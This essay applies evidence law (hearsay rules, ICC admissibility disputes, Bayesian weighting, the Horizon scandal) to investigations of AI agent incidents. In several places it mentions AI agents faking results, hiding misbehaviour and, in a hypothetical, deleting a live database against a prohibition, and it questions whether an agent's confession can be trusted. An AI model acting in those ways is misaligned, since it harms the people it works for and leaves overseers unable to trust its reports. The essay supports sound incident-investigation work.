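In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's preliminary report, published that May, put the first detection of Herzberg at about six seconds before impact, and the final report, in 2019, put it at 5.6 seconds. According to the car's data, the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian.

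The driving software's data recorded what the software had calculated, but not what the operator had been doing. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the car's control display and that neither of her phones was in use until after the crash. The preliminary report attributed this to her without adopting it as fact. Records that police obtained from the streaming service Hulu showed that her account had been playing a television programme until about the time of the crash. They couldn't show whether she was watching, but a camera inside the car had recorded her repeatedly looking down. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her.

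Investigators could compare her statement with a video and another company's records, so they didn't have to exclude it to avoid being misled. No similar evidence shows whether the camping agent had taken in an instruction.

The NTSB also depends on companies to interpret some vehicle logs. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, in 2016, investigators needed Tesla to convert the car's data into readable measurements because no commercial tool could do it. The NTSB later recommended that such data be available in a common format. Until that happens, investigators may need the company they are investigating to convert the main evidence for them.

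### Can a finding rest on hearsay alone?

Federal agencies hold hearings on matters such as licences, penalties and benefits. In formal hearings, 5 U.S.C. 556(d) allows them to receive "any oral or documentary evidence", although they should exclude what is irrelevant or unduly repetitious. Under the same provision, they may issue an order only if "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence" supports it. Agencies therefore test reliability after admitting the evidence, when they make a finding.

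Some courts once went further and required at least some evidence that would be admissible in an ordinary trial. The best-known example is *Carroll v. Knickerbocker Ice Co.*, which New York's highest court decided in 1916. A delivery man told his wife and doctors that a block of ice had fallen on him, and he died within days. People at the scene had seen no accident, and doctors found no bruises. The court held that the state commission could hear his statements but could not award compensation on them alone. Lawyers call this the residuum rule, because a residue of legally admissible evidence has to remain once the hearsay is set aside.

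One weakness of the rule is that it sorts evidence by legal category, so a scrap of poor but admissible evidence can satisfy it while several careful written reports cannot.

The US Supreme Court faced that problem in *Richardson v. Perales* (1971). Pedro Perales, a truck driver, claimed disability benefits for a back injury, and his own doctor testified that he was disabled. The agency rejected the claim largely on written reports by doctors who did not attend the hearing. By six votes to three, the Court held that such reports could be substantial evidence. Five doctors had examined Perales, the Court saw no reason to think them biased, and their reports were broadly consistent. Perales could also have summoned them for questioning but had not. Justice William Douglas dissented, objecting that Perales had lost because of evidence from doctors whom nobody had cross-examined.

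*Perales* is sometimes cited as proof that agencies can rely on hearsay, and the Court gave reasons for trusting the particular medical reports in that case. Few of those reasons apply to an AI agent's statement such as "I knew I was not allowed to do that". The reports came from five doctors who had each examined the patient, and asking a model the same question five times does not provide equivalent evidence.

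California keeps a version of the older rule for many state hearings. Under its Government Code, hearsay can supplement or explain other evidence, but if a party objects in time, hearsay alone cannot support a finding unless a civil court would admit it. A cautious investigator might want a similar threshold for the confession. But like the federal hearsay rule, California's rule would probably not cover a model's statements, so an investigator who copied it for AI agents would have to include those statements explicitly.

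### Rule now or at the end?

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Panels of judges decide both law and fact. Under the court's founding treaty, judges "may" rule on whether evidence is relevant or admissible, and they have disagreed for more than a decade about when they should.

The dispute began with the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician charged over atrocities by his militia. In November 2010, before the trial started, his judges provisionally admitted everything on the prosecution's list of evidence. A dissenting judge objected in ICC (2010) that the court's rules contain no such thing as provisional admissibility. Both sides appealed, according to International Justice Monitor (2011). The defence complained that it would not learn which evidence counted until it had finished presenting its case, and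 the prosecutor said the judges should have assessed the items one by one. According to a later decision, ICC (2012), the appeals judges agreed that admitting the whole list without examining each item was an error, but they allowed trial judges to postpone their rulings on admissibility if the trial stayed fair.

Judges used that freedom in the trial of Laurent Gbagbo, a former president of Côte d'Ivoire, and Charles Blé Goudé, his youth minister. In December 2016 a majority accepted 161 prosecution items into the file as "submitted", without deciding whether they were admissible. Some documents had no date, signature or name, and the defence disputed the claim that others came from the Ivorian police force.

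The majority reasoned that later evidence might show the value of a document that looked weak or irrelevant on its own. The appeals judges upheld the decision in the ICC's *The Prosecutor v. Laurent Gbagbo and Charles Blé Goudé* (2017). They added that other evidence can also help to establish authenticity, that the defence could object again if new information emerged, and that the trial judges already knew about the doubts. A commentary from the Case Matrix Network supports a similar approach for judges who compare rival accounts of events. These judges can check relevance first and assess reliability once they can see all the evidence together.

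Henderson rejected this in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Henderson* (2016). The defence had to spend its limited time answering documents that the judges might later disregard, including papers about tax exemptions for imported vehicles whose relevance nobody had explained. The prosecution suffered too, because it would not learn until the verdict which gaps it should have filled. Henderson also doubted that waiting saved any time, since the judges would have to assess every item eventually. He argued that the parties have little reason to be careful about what they submit if judges accept everything.

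The majority was right that records can support each other, as the camping agent's log and the provider's log do. That is a reason to leave a ruling open, but any defect in a record should still be explained. Henderson pointed out that the judges had ordered the parties to explain each item's relevance and authenticity when they submitted it, but imposed no consequence when the prosecution did not fully comply.

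The trial ended in acquittals in January 2019, before the defence had presented its case. Cuno Tarfusser, the presiding judge, had voted to defer the rulings. *Why the ICC acquitted Laurent Gbagbo and Charles Blé Goudé* (2019) reports that he later wrote of "sifting through mountains of documents" and called the evidence exceptionally weak. TheNigeriaLawyer quotes a remark in the written reasons that the prosecution's documents would have failed "even the most rudimentary admissibility test in many domestic systems". The prosecutor appealed the acquittals and lost.

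So the weak documents did not produce a wrongful conviction, and supporters of deferral can say that the judges discounted them correctly. But reaching that result took three years of trial, with both men in custody. Earlier rulings might have shortened the case, but nobody can be sure, because the prosecution might have replaced any documents the judges excluded.

The choice had clearer consequences for Bemba. His trial judges convicted him in 2016, and the appeals judges overturned the conviction three to two in June 2018. All three judges in the majority traced many of their concerns to the trial judges' failure to rule on admissibility, although Amnesty International's *Time to Clarify ICC Rules on Admission of Evidence* explains that the reversal was not based on the admission of evidence as such. Two of the three, Christine Van den Wyngaert and Howard Morrison, complained that they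 often could not tell what evidence a finding rested on, and wrote that judges must rule on everything the parties submit. Morrison had joined the unanimous 2017 decision in Gbagbo's case, although that appeal did not cover the general policy of waiting.

The third, Chile Eboe-Osuji, observed that a convicted person normally has to show that an error affected the verdict. That is very hard if the judges never said which disputed items they used. Similarly, if a company's report cites "the transcripts" as a whole and the reasoning traces later prove unreliable, readers won't know which conclusions to discard.

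The IBA (2020), an international lawyers' association, urged the ICC to require prompt decisions on objections, but according to a training note from Wayamo (2024), judges still usually assess evidence at the end of the trial. They can rule earlier, as they did in February 2023 on a disputed video in which a man introduced himself by the accused's name and nickname. A majority upheld that ruling on appeal.

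### What AI investigators have so far

METR proposed in July 2026 that AI companies track incidents of agent misbehavior and investigate the worst ones in depth. According to The Decoder, it had already documented 44 cases at four leading developers, including faked results and attempts to hide misbehavior. METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

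Beyond the event itself, investigators would ask whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour. To find out, they would need to run the models and search the training data. In the most thorough inquiries, they would also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed.

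These are questions about an agent's propensities, which courts treat warily. Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops a party from using a person's character to prove what that person did on a particular occasion. METR has good reason to ask these questions because it wants to prevent the next incident. But establishing what an agent tends to do takes different evidence from establishing what it did in one incident. If copies of the camping agent deleted the live database in 30 of 100 reruns, the company would know that it had a serious problem, but not whether the agent had registered the prohibition at 14:07.

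As The Decoder describes it, METR's proposal covers investigators' questions, access and independence, but does not include a test that a transcript or reasoning trace must pass before it supports a conclusion about motive. The outside team that studied the Hugging Face attack checked its transcripts for gaps, but no rule required it to.

Laws on AI incidents mostly concern what companies must report and how fast. Sidhu and colleagues list the deadlines in the EU's AI Act as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's law also sets a threshold for reporting, which is a "reasonable likelihood" that the AI system caused the harm. Until the company has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could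 affect a later inquiry, much as the NTSB forbids anyone to open a flight recorder at the scene.

Neither provision specifies what evidence would show that a model knew about a rule or meant to deceive. New York has adopted California's definition of a reportable incident, which covers some deception by models, so a company in either state may have to decide such questions within days. Sidhu and colleagues found no standardised requirements for monitoring or reporting across the laws and frameworks they compared. No AI company appears to have published a standard of evidence for its own investigations.

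One classification scheme used by the AI Incident Database marks each suggested technical cause as "known" or "potential". The label shows how confident the classifier was, but not what would justify changing it.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, far longer than the legal deadlines allow. Companies will therefore have to send their first reports before anyone has properly tested the records. Like the NTSB, they could mark the early findings as unvalidated and check the records behind them before the final report.

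## When does leaving evidence out give a better answer?

An investigator who weighs every record correctly never expects to do better by leaving one out. But people misjudge evidence, and an investigator who badly overrates a weak record would reach a more accurate conclusion without it. A short calculation shows how large the mistake must be before leaving the record out helps. Experiments on judges and mock jurors give some idea of whether people make mistakes that large.

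### The argument for admitting everything

The English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham attacked the rules that kept evidence out of court in his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827). Scholars call his position free proof (Fisher, *Truth, Reason, Justice, and Evidence Law*, 2023). The argument is that relevant evidence carries information, because it makes a fact more or less probable, and that a competent fact-finder can give each item the weight it deserves, even if that is very little. Excluding an item can therefore only lose information.

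*Evidence Law and the Jury* (2008) calls the common law of evidence counterintuitive, because truth seems most likely to emerge when people reason freely from everything available. The usual explanation for rules that exclude evidence is that jurors are untrained, which doesn't apply where there is no jury. *Binding Hercules* (Wittlin, 2023) quotes the legal scholar Charles McCormick, who in 1931 called the rules "absurdly inappropriate to any tribunal or proceeding where there is no jury".

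Another defence of free proof doesn't assume that judges are cleverer than jurors. Unlike a jury, a judge or an investigator can write down reasons for others to check, so there is less need to control what evidence they hear. This is a good argument if the reasons are specific. If investigators write only "we gave the agent's statement limited weight", readers can't check their reasoning.

The argument depends mainly on the second step, that the fact-finder can discount an item correctly.

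### What a weak confession is worth

Suppose the camping company's investigator has not yet read the agent's later statement and thinks it equally likely that the agent had or had not registered the prohibition. Suppose that 60% of agents that had registered it would confess when asked, and so would 40% of agents that had not. These figures are invented. They give a confession a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so the investigator should put the probability that the agent had registered the prohibition at 60% if it confesses and 40% if it does not.

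One way to score a belief is by its squared error, where lower is better. The truth counts as 1 if the agent knew and 0 if it didn't, and the score is the square of the difference between the belief and the truth. An investigator who is 60% confident that the agent knew scores 0.4² = 0.16 if it did and 0.6² = 0.36 if it didn't.

| What the investigator does with a confession | Resulting belief | Calculation | Expected squared error |
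|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50% | 0.5² | 0.25 |
| Weighs it correctly | 60% | 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² | 0.24 |
| Treats it as a ratio of 10 | 91% | 0.6 × 0.09² + 0.4 × 0.91² | 0.34 |

When there is no confession, the third investigator makes the same mistake in reverse, treating its absence as 10:1 evidence that the agent didn't know, so the expected error is 0.34 whether or not the agent confesses. Compared with leaving the confession out, reading it correctly improves the score by only 0.01, while overrating it this much worsens the score by about 0.09.

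If *p* is the correct belief after seeing the item and *b* is the belief the investigator actually forms, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*b* − *p*)². The first term is the uncertainty that remains however careful the investigator is, and the second is the error added by misjudging the item. An investigator who ignores the item stays at 0.5, so the added error is (0.5 − *p*)². Overrating the item is therefore worse than ignoring it when *b* is further above *p* than *p* is above 0.5, or *b* > 2*p* − 0.5. For this confession, the break-even belief is 70%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2.3.

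| True ratio | Correct belief | Break-even belief | Ratio the investigator would have to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | Anything above 1 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 70% | Above 2.3 |
| 2 | 67% | 83% | Above 5 |
| 2.5 | 71% | 93% | Above 13 |
| 3 | 75% | 100% | No ratio is high enough |

If the true ratio is 3 or more, even an investigator who treats the confession as conclusive does no worse than one who ignores it. Underrating a confession never makes exclusion the better choice, because any belief between 50% and the correct one is better than 50%. On these assumptions, excluding evidence can give a better answer only when the evidence is weak and people overrate it.

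### Changing the assumptions

The calculation starts from even odds, but an investigator often starts by thinking an accusation is probably false. With a starting belief of *q*, the break-even belief becomes 2*p* − *q*. Once the item has appeared, a large enough overstatement can make exclusion better unless the true ratio is at least 1 + 1/*q*. This minimum is 3 for a starting belief of 50% and 11 for a starting belief of 10%.

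The fingerprint example started from odds of 100:1 against the suspect, which raises the required ratio to 102. The FBI study's ratio of over 500:1 is high enough, but the Miami study's 22:1 is not. Someone who took a Miami examiner's match as conclusive would do worse than someone who never heard about the match. So evidence that is quite strong by ordinary standards can do harm if the accusation was unlikely to begin with.

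The calculation also assumes that a missing confession is as informative as a confession. Suppose instead that 90% of agents that had registered the rule would confess, and so would 60% of those that hadn't. A confession would still be 1.5:1 evidence that the agent had registered the rule, but no confession would be 4:1 evidence that it hadn't. An investigator who refused to consider the agent's answer would lose the more informative of the two possible results.

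Squared error suits an investigator who reports a probability, and it penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. But many investigators have to answer yes or no. If the question is whether the agent more likely than not knew, and the investigator starts from even odds, overrating the confession does no harm, because 60% and 91% both lead to a yes. Overrating it can do harm when other evidence points the other way. If the chance that the agent knew is 25% based on the logs and the reasoning trace, a correctly weighed confession raises it to 33%, and the answer is still no. An investigator who gives the confession a likelihood ratio of 10 arrives at 77% and answers yes, which will be wrong two times in three.

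A higher standard of proof doesn't necessarily prevent this. If a false accusation were so harmful that the investigator required 90% certainty, an investigator who started at even odds would still reach that standard on the overrated confession alone.

Real investigations also involve several records, some of which repeat each other. Suppose the agent confesses, the AI-written summary repeats the confession, and a manager's memo repeats the summary. Together the three are no stronger evidence than the confession alone, so the correct belief is still 60%. An investigator who treats them as independent multiplies three factors of 1.5, gets about 3.4, and becomes 77% confident that the agent knew. That is above the break-even point of 70%, so the investigator does worse than someone who ignored all three records, despite giving each one its correct individual weight. With only two of the records,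 the result would be 69%, just below the break-even point. Excluding the copies and keeping the original corrects the error.

Other records, such as the reasoning trace and the log, can be worth more together than separately. An investigator who excludes the trace before reading the log could lose much more than the 0.01 in the example.

### Can judges ignore what they have seen?

The best-known test of judges is *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), by Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski. They gave written cases to 265 judges at five conferences. For each case, a control group saw only the ordinary evidence. Other judges also saw information they were legally required to disregard, and in most of the cases they first ruled on whether to admit it. The table compares the control group with the judges who excluded the extra information or had a duty to ignore it.

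| Extra information | Control group | Judges who had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average award of $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff's demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average award of $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private talk with a lawyer | 55.6% found for the plaintiff | 29.2% |
| Alleged rape victim's sexual history | 49.1% convicted | 20.0% |
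| Plaintiff's old fraud conviction | Average award of $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts prosecutors had promised not to use | 78 months in prison | 85.9 months |
| Drugs and a gun that police found in a search | 23.9% thought the search justified | 27.7% |
| Confession after police refused a lawyer | 17.7% convicted | 20.7% |

The differences in the last two rows were small enough to be due to chance, and the result for the old conviction was borderline. In the other cases, the information clearly influenced the judges.

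Most of these results don't test whether judges overrate bad evidence, though they are often cited to show that judges do. In the conversation with the lawyer, the plaintiff admitted that he had never asked for the film credit he was suing over. The law protects such conversations so that clients will speak openly, not because they are unreliable. A judge who let the admission influence the verdict was probably closer to the truth. Wittlin says more generally that this research mostly concerns whether judges can disregard information, not whether they overvalue it. The results on settlement demands are better evidence of overvaluing. A demand may partly reflect how badly a plaintiff was hurt, but it is also a bargaining position, and it changed average awards by a factor of two or three.

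The study is stronger evidence against a common compromise, in which an investigator reads everything and promises to give the unreliable parts no weight. It is also evidence against having the same person read the evidence and then apply a threshold to it. Seven of the 24 judges who ruled the lawyer's conversation inadmissible found for the plaintiff, as did 3 of the 12 who admitted it. The numbers are small, but the ruling made no detectable difference once the judges had heard the conversation.

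More encouragingly, the judges managed to set aside a confession that police obtained after the suspect had twice asked for a lawyer, even though it included details the police hadn't told him. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may be more careful when an appeal is likely, as it was in this case and in the search case, but say that testing this would take more data. If they are right, a company investigator whose findings nobody reviews has less reason to be careful. The search result is weak evidence of success, because the experiment had only about a one in five chance of detecting a real difference of ten percentage points.

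Later research hasn't settled how judges compare with other people. Wittlin cites a 2019 study in which judges gave less weight than laypeople to evidence about a person's character, but were just as likely to blame personality for behaviour that circumstances could explain. Spellman, in *On the Supposed Expertise of Judges in Evaluating Evidence*, describes research on judges' reasoning as sparse and research comparing judges with jurors as sparser still.

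### When admission makes evidence more persuasive

There is much more research on jurors. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it supported. The effect was small but consistent, and instructing jurors to ignore the evidence did not remove it. Jurors may comply better when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible. Evidence also had more influence when one side objected to it and the judge then admitted it.

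Schweitzer and Saks (2009), in *The Gatekeeper Effect*, studied why admission might have this effect. In two mock-trial experiments, participants read a trial summary that included expert scientific evidence. Schweitzer and Saks varied the judge's decision to admit the evidence, the quality of the evidence and the expert's credibility. Participants were less critical of the evidence, and more persuaded by it, when they read it as part of a trial than when they read it outside a courtroom context. Telling them that the judge had evaluated it made no further difference. Schweitzer and Saks infer that people already assume judges check evidence before a jury hears it.

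A threshold that lets poor evidence through may be worse than no threshold, because people trust what has passed it. But even without a threshold, readers may assume that someone has checked the evidence when nobody has. If the camping company's official report quotes "I knew I was not allowed to do that" under the heading "Findings", its customers may reasonably think that somebody tested the statement.

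### Rules for people who trust their own judgement

In *On the Supposed Jury-Dependence of Evidence Law*, Schauer (2006) challenged the idea that only jurors need rules of evidence. According to Wittlin, he argued that judges often have the same cognitive failings as jurors, and that professionals tend to overestimate their own abilities. An investigator who feels sure they can properly discount a confession may therefore be wrong.

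Critics in Bentham's tradition accept that a judge may exclude an unreliable item, but object to excluding whole classes of evidence. In *In Defense of Rule-Based Evidence Law* (2008), Schauer answered them by comparing exclusionary rules to the rules in rule consequentialism, a family of moral theories that judge a rule by the results of generally following it. A rule against relying on untested confessions will sometimes exclude a true and useful one, but it can still give better results overall if investigators are bad at picking the exceptions.

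On the earlier figures, with a true ratio of 1.5, the rule loses 0.01 each time it stops an investigator who would have weighed the confession correctly, and gains about 0.09 each time it stops one who would have treated the confession as a ratio of 10. If all investigators were of one type or the other, the rule would break even when about one in ten overrated the confession that badly, but nobody has measured how many do.

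Dale Nance, another law professor, gave a different reason for exclusion in *The Best Evidence Principle* (1988). He argued that the rules of evidence largely serve to make parties produce the best evidence reasonably available to them. On this view, exclusion can improve the evidence even if the fact-finder weighs everything perfectly. For example, a company that can establish what its agent knew by asking it one question has little reason to pay for an experiment that puts the same question to agents that never received the prohibition.

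Schauer made a similar point about hearsay, and Sinnott-Armstrong disputes it in *Which Evidence Law?* (2006). He replies that judges don't need a rule to get better evidence, because they can demand it or announce that they will give second-hand accounts less weight. That is a good answer for a regulator with legal power to demand records and tests. It is less convincing for outside researchers who study an incident with the company's permission, because their only way to press for a better test may be to refuse to base a finding on the confession.

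Sinnott-Armstrong also points out that a judge has to hear much of an expert's evidence to decide whether to admit it, and by then it is too late to avoid its influence. A second judge could make the ruling, but Sinnott-Armstrong thinks the courts are too busy for that. Wittlin suggests, as a compromise, that a second judge rule only on the most harmful evidence. An investigation team could do this with little effort by having one engineer test the confession and pass it on only if the test supports it. Until then, the colleague who decides what the agent knew would work from the logs and the trace.

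A threshold also gives power to whoever applies it. *The Role of Ideology in Judicial Evaluations of Experts* examined rulings on whether to exclude plaintiffs' scientific experts in a series of lawsuits. Several rulings concerned the same expert, so the study could separate differences between judges from differences between experts. It found that judges' ideology had an important effect on the outcome. An AI company that investigates its own agent has a more direct interest in the outcome than a judge does, and it could use a vague reliability test to exclude embarrassing evidence. This is a strong reason to write the test down before anyone has seen the evidence. Wittlin adds that judges who have to give reasons for a ruling may reconsider it if they can't find any.

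### Careful readers can be misled too

In the cases so far, exclusion has helped only because someone misjudged the evidence or needed an incentive to find better evidence. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2018) shows that exclusion can help even when everyone is rational. In its model, a party to a lawsuit has private information and may also hold a document, which it can choose to disclose. A jury then estimates whether the party's claim is true, and the estimate is scored by squared error, as in the confession example.

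They give the example of a man accused of robbing a shop at 10 p.m. who has a video of himself in a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. The video suggests innocence, although he could have driven to the shop in time. His decision to show it may also be evidence. Jurors might think that only a guilty man would have bothered to arrange an alibi, or that an innocent man would be keener to produce the video. If they guess wrongly about who discloses such videos, they can move further from the truth, even though each reasons correctly from that guess.

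Bull and Watson conclude that a court should exclude evidence when its disclosure could reveal more about the party than the evidence proves on its own. They compare policies by their worst possible outcomes, so a court that cared about average results might admit more. The problem disappears if the jury knows it will see the video whenever one exists. A company that chooses which of an agent's confessions to publish creates the same uncertainty as the man with the video. A duty to hand over every answer the agent gave would remove that uncertainty without excluding any evidence.

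### Why the true ratio is usually unknown

The calculations so far assumed the true ratio was known, but an investigator who has only the confession doesn't know the two rates that determine it. A supporter of free proof can reply that investigators should use their best estimate. This works in principle, but even a modest overestimate of the ratio can make it better to exclude the confession. Suppose an investigator considers two possibilities equally likely. In one, 90% of agents that had registered the rule would confess, as would 45% of those that had not, giving a ratio of 2. In the other, 90% of both groups would confess, giving a ratio of 1. Averaging the rates gives 90% against 67.5%, a ratio of about 1.3, so the correct belief is 57% and the break-even belief is 64%. An investigator who assumed the more favourable ratio of 2 would be 67% confident that the agent knew the rule, and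 would do worse than one who ignored the confession.

Validation replaces the guess with measured rates, if testers question enough agents whose knowledge they have established independently. Twenty agents that had registered the prohibition and twenty that had not would be too few, because 12 confessions in the first group and 8 in the second could easily be chance. With 200 in each group, 120 confessions against 80 would be good evidence of a real difference, though the ratio would still be only 1.5. An investigator who used that ratio would have no reason to exclude the confession for being weak. The report could state the ratio, so that a reader who thought the confession had counted for too much could redo the calculation.

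## What if records are presumed sound, or are missing?

Under some legal rules, the fact-finder must assume that a record is reliable until somebody shows otherwise. Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption. The record then counts as evidence, and whoever disputes it has to find the faults. Other rules apply when a record is missing, and the usual assumption is that it would have hurt the party who should have kept it. Both kinds of rule matter for AI agents because one company often holds all the records and everyone else has to ask for them.

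From 1984, a party relying on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to prove that the computer worked. From 2000, courts presumed that it did, and they convicted hundreds of people based on records from faulty accounting software.

### The test that England dropped

The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces the main part of section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which set a threshold test. A document produced by a computer could not prove a fact stated in it unless the party offering it showed two things. The first was that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking the statement inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. The second was that the computer had been "operating properly" at all material times, or that any fault did not affect the document's accuracy.

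The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 and put nothing in its place. It thought the section missed the main source of errors, people entering wrong information, and was getting harder to comply with as systems grew more complex. The Post Office, which prosecuted its own branch managers, had written to the commission in 1995 emphatically supporting the change, according to Computer Weekly.

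Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly at the relevant time. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working. The draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes shifts the burden in a similar way. Such a rule is fair only if the person who must make the first showing can get the evidence to do so.

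The presumption also fits language models badly. When a model invents a reason for deleting a database, its software may be working exactly as intended, so presuming that the computer worked properly does not show that a statement such as "I knew I was not allowed to do that" is true.

### What happened with Horizon

Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. The subpostmasters who ran local branches were mostly self-employed, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded repayment, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters itself, as English law allows.

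Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence, according to Mayer Brown (2025). There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. In May 2024, Parliament passed an Act to quash the Horizon convictions as a group.

The software's faults were revealed in a civil case, *Bates v Post Office*, brought by about 550 claimants. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that the original version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". Its replacement was better but still had a significant number of bugs. Bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts many times, and Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Experts for both sides agreed there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had caused lasting errors in accounts.

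Fujitsu recorded such faults in its Known Error Log, which the Post Office resisted disclosing in the civil case. A subpostmaster on trial would have needed a record like this to rebut the presumption, and few could have known to ask for it. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, points out that subpostmasters were not IT experts and lacked the accounting skills to locate a fault. It calls rebuttal "unreasonably difficult bordering on oppressive".

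Software can be right most of the time and still cause most of the shortfalls it reports. The Post Office could also say with some truth that Horizon was usually right, but for this reason that is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 branches each produce 12 monthly accounts a year, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account in 1,000. That makes 120 false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another 60, the software causes two thirds of all shortfalls, even though 99.9% of accounts are free of such errors. Prosecutors looked only at accounts with shortfalls, where an error was most likely.

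An investigator who opens an agent's log after an incident makes a similar selection. Even if nearly all log entries are correct, the entry for an unexplained deletion is more likely than most to be wrong.

### Would the old test have stopped the convictions?

Campaigners often blame the repeal of section 69 for the convictions. In *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt*, Elkington asks whether the repeal made them possible and whether Parliament should reinstate the section. There is a decent case that the repeal did make them possible. Under section 69, the Post Office would have had to find somebody to vouch for Horizon in each contested trial, and an honest Fujitsu engineer who checked the error records might have refused. Some prosecutions would have collapsed, and a few collapses might have led people to question Horizon years earlier.

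Horizon spread to branches across the country at about the time Parliament changed the law, so the rise from 90 convictions to more than 900 doesn't settle whether the change in the law was the cause. Mayer Brown adds that the vast majority of the earlier 90 convictions came after Horizon first came into use in 1996. Section 69 was still in force then, so if those cases relied on Horizon, the section's test did not prevent them.

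Section 69 had also become easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a witness did not need to be a computer expert to meet it. A store detective who was familiar with the shop's tills could testify that they had been working. In Post Office cases years after the repeal, Fujitsu staff were still signing witness statements that closely followed section 69's wording, so the Post Office could evidently get that assurance when it wanted it.

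The Justice Gap, an online magazine about law, argues that the repeal of section 69 made prosecutions easier but left defence lawyers free to challenge the evidence, and asks why so few did. The lawyer for Seema Misra, a subpostmaster tried in 2010, did try, and the defence had its own computer expert. The prosecution called a Fujitsu engineer to support Horizon, much as section 69 would have required, and the jury convicted her. The defence still lacked the records that could have contradicted the engineer.

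Other subpostmasters pleaded guilty, often to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a theft charge, so no court examined the evidence against them. An admissibility test does little to protect defendants whose cases never go to trial.

I suspect section 69 would have prevented some of the convictions, but not most of them. A rule requiring the Post Office to disclose the list of known errors before relying on Horizon would probably have prevented more.

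### Reform by late 2026

The government invited views on the presumption from January to April 2025. In September 2026 it was still promising on its web page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

The proposed boundary is awkward. The government wants any reform to cover evidence that software, including AI, generates, and to leave out evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and reports of a phone's contents. The AI-written summary in the database case would clearly be covered, but the cloud provider's log might count as a mere recording and so still benefit from the presumption. Horizon itself both recorded what staff entered at the counter and calculated what should be in the till.

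Members of the House of Lords tried to move faster. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing section 69 back, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported the amendment in its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), partly because of AI and deepfakes. Chakrabarti withdrew it and in March proposed a version that would have abolished the presumption. Under that version, computer evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

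The second draft is better because it doesn't require proof that a computer worked when nobody doubts it. That answers much of the case against reform. Ministers of both main parties have resisted change on the ground that nearly every prosecution uses computer evidence, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. But a court would still have to decide what makes a challenge reasonable. If the challenger must first point to a specific fault, the defendant will be in the same position as the subpostmasters were.

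Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the Lords about a letter from the minister comparing the rules in other countries. According to his summary, reported by Parallel Parliament, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. He observed that criminal courts in those countries still function. This suggests that a stricter rule is workable, but not that it catches errors, because people can sign the required forms without checking the evidence.

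Chakrabarti withdrew the March amendment too. Arbuthnot had left a meeting with the impression that the minister meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron, another supporter, called this a "quick fix" and asked how someone harmed by a computer error could prove it without access to the system.

The rules have not changed much so far. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer, meant to encourage compliance with existing conditions. But the committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly in force since 5 October, did not change the part on hearsay. The committee's powers may also be limited. In its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), members agreed that their rules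 could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so if the same reasoning applies, the committee could require earlier notice or fuller information, but only Parliament or the higher courts could remove the presumption.

The presumption still stands, and disputes continue. Capture, an older Post Office system that ran from floppy disks, also had faults. Lord Beamish, who first raised the issue, told the Lords that the Post Office had said it held no information about the system, and that campaigners had to piece the details together from individuals. In March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, which was brought on behalf of a woman who had since died.

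### Why a company might prefer bad logs

Capture shows the opposite danger from Horizon, that an organisation may escape blame because a record no longer exists. A strict threshold can make this worse.

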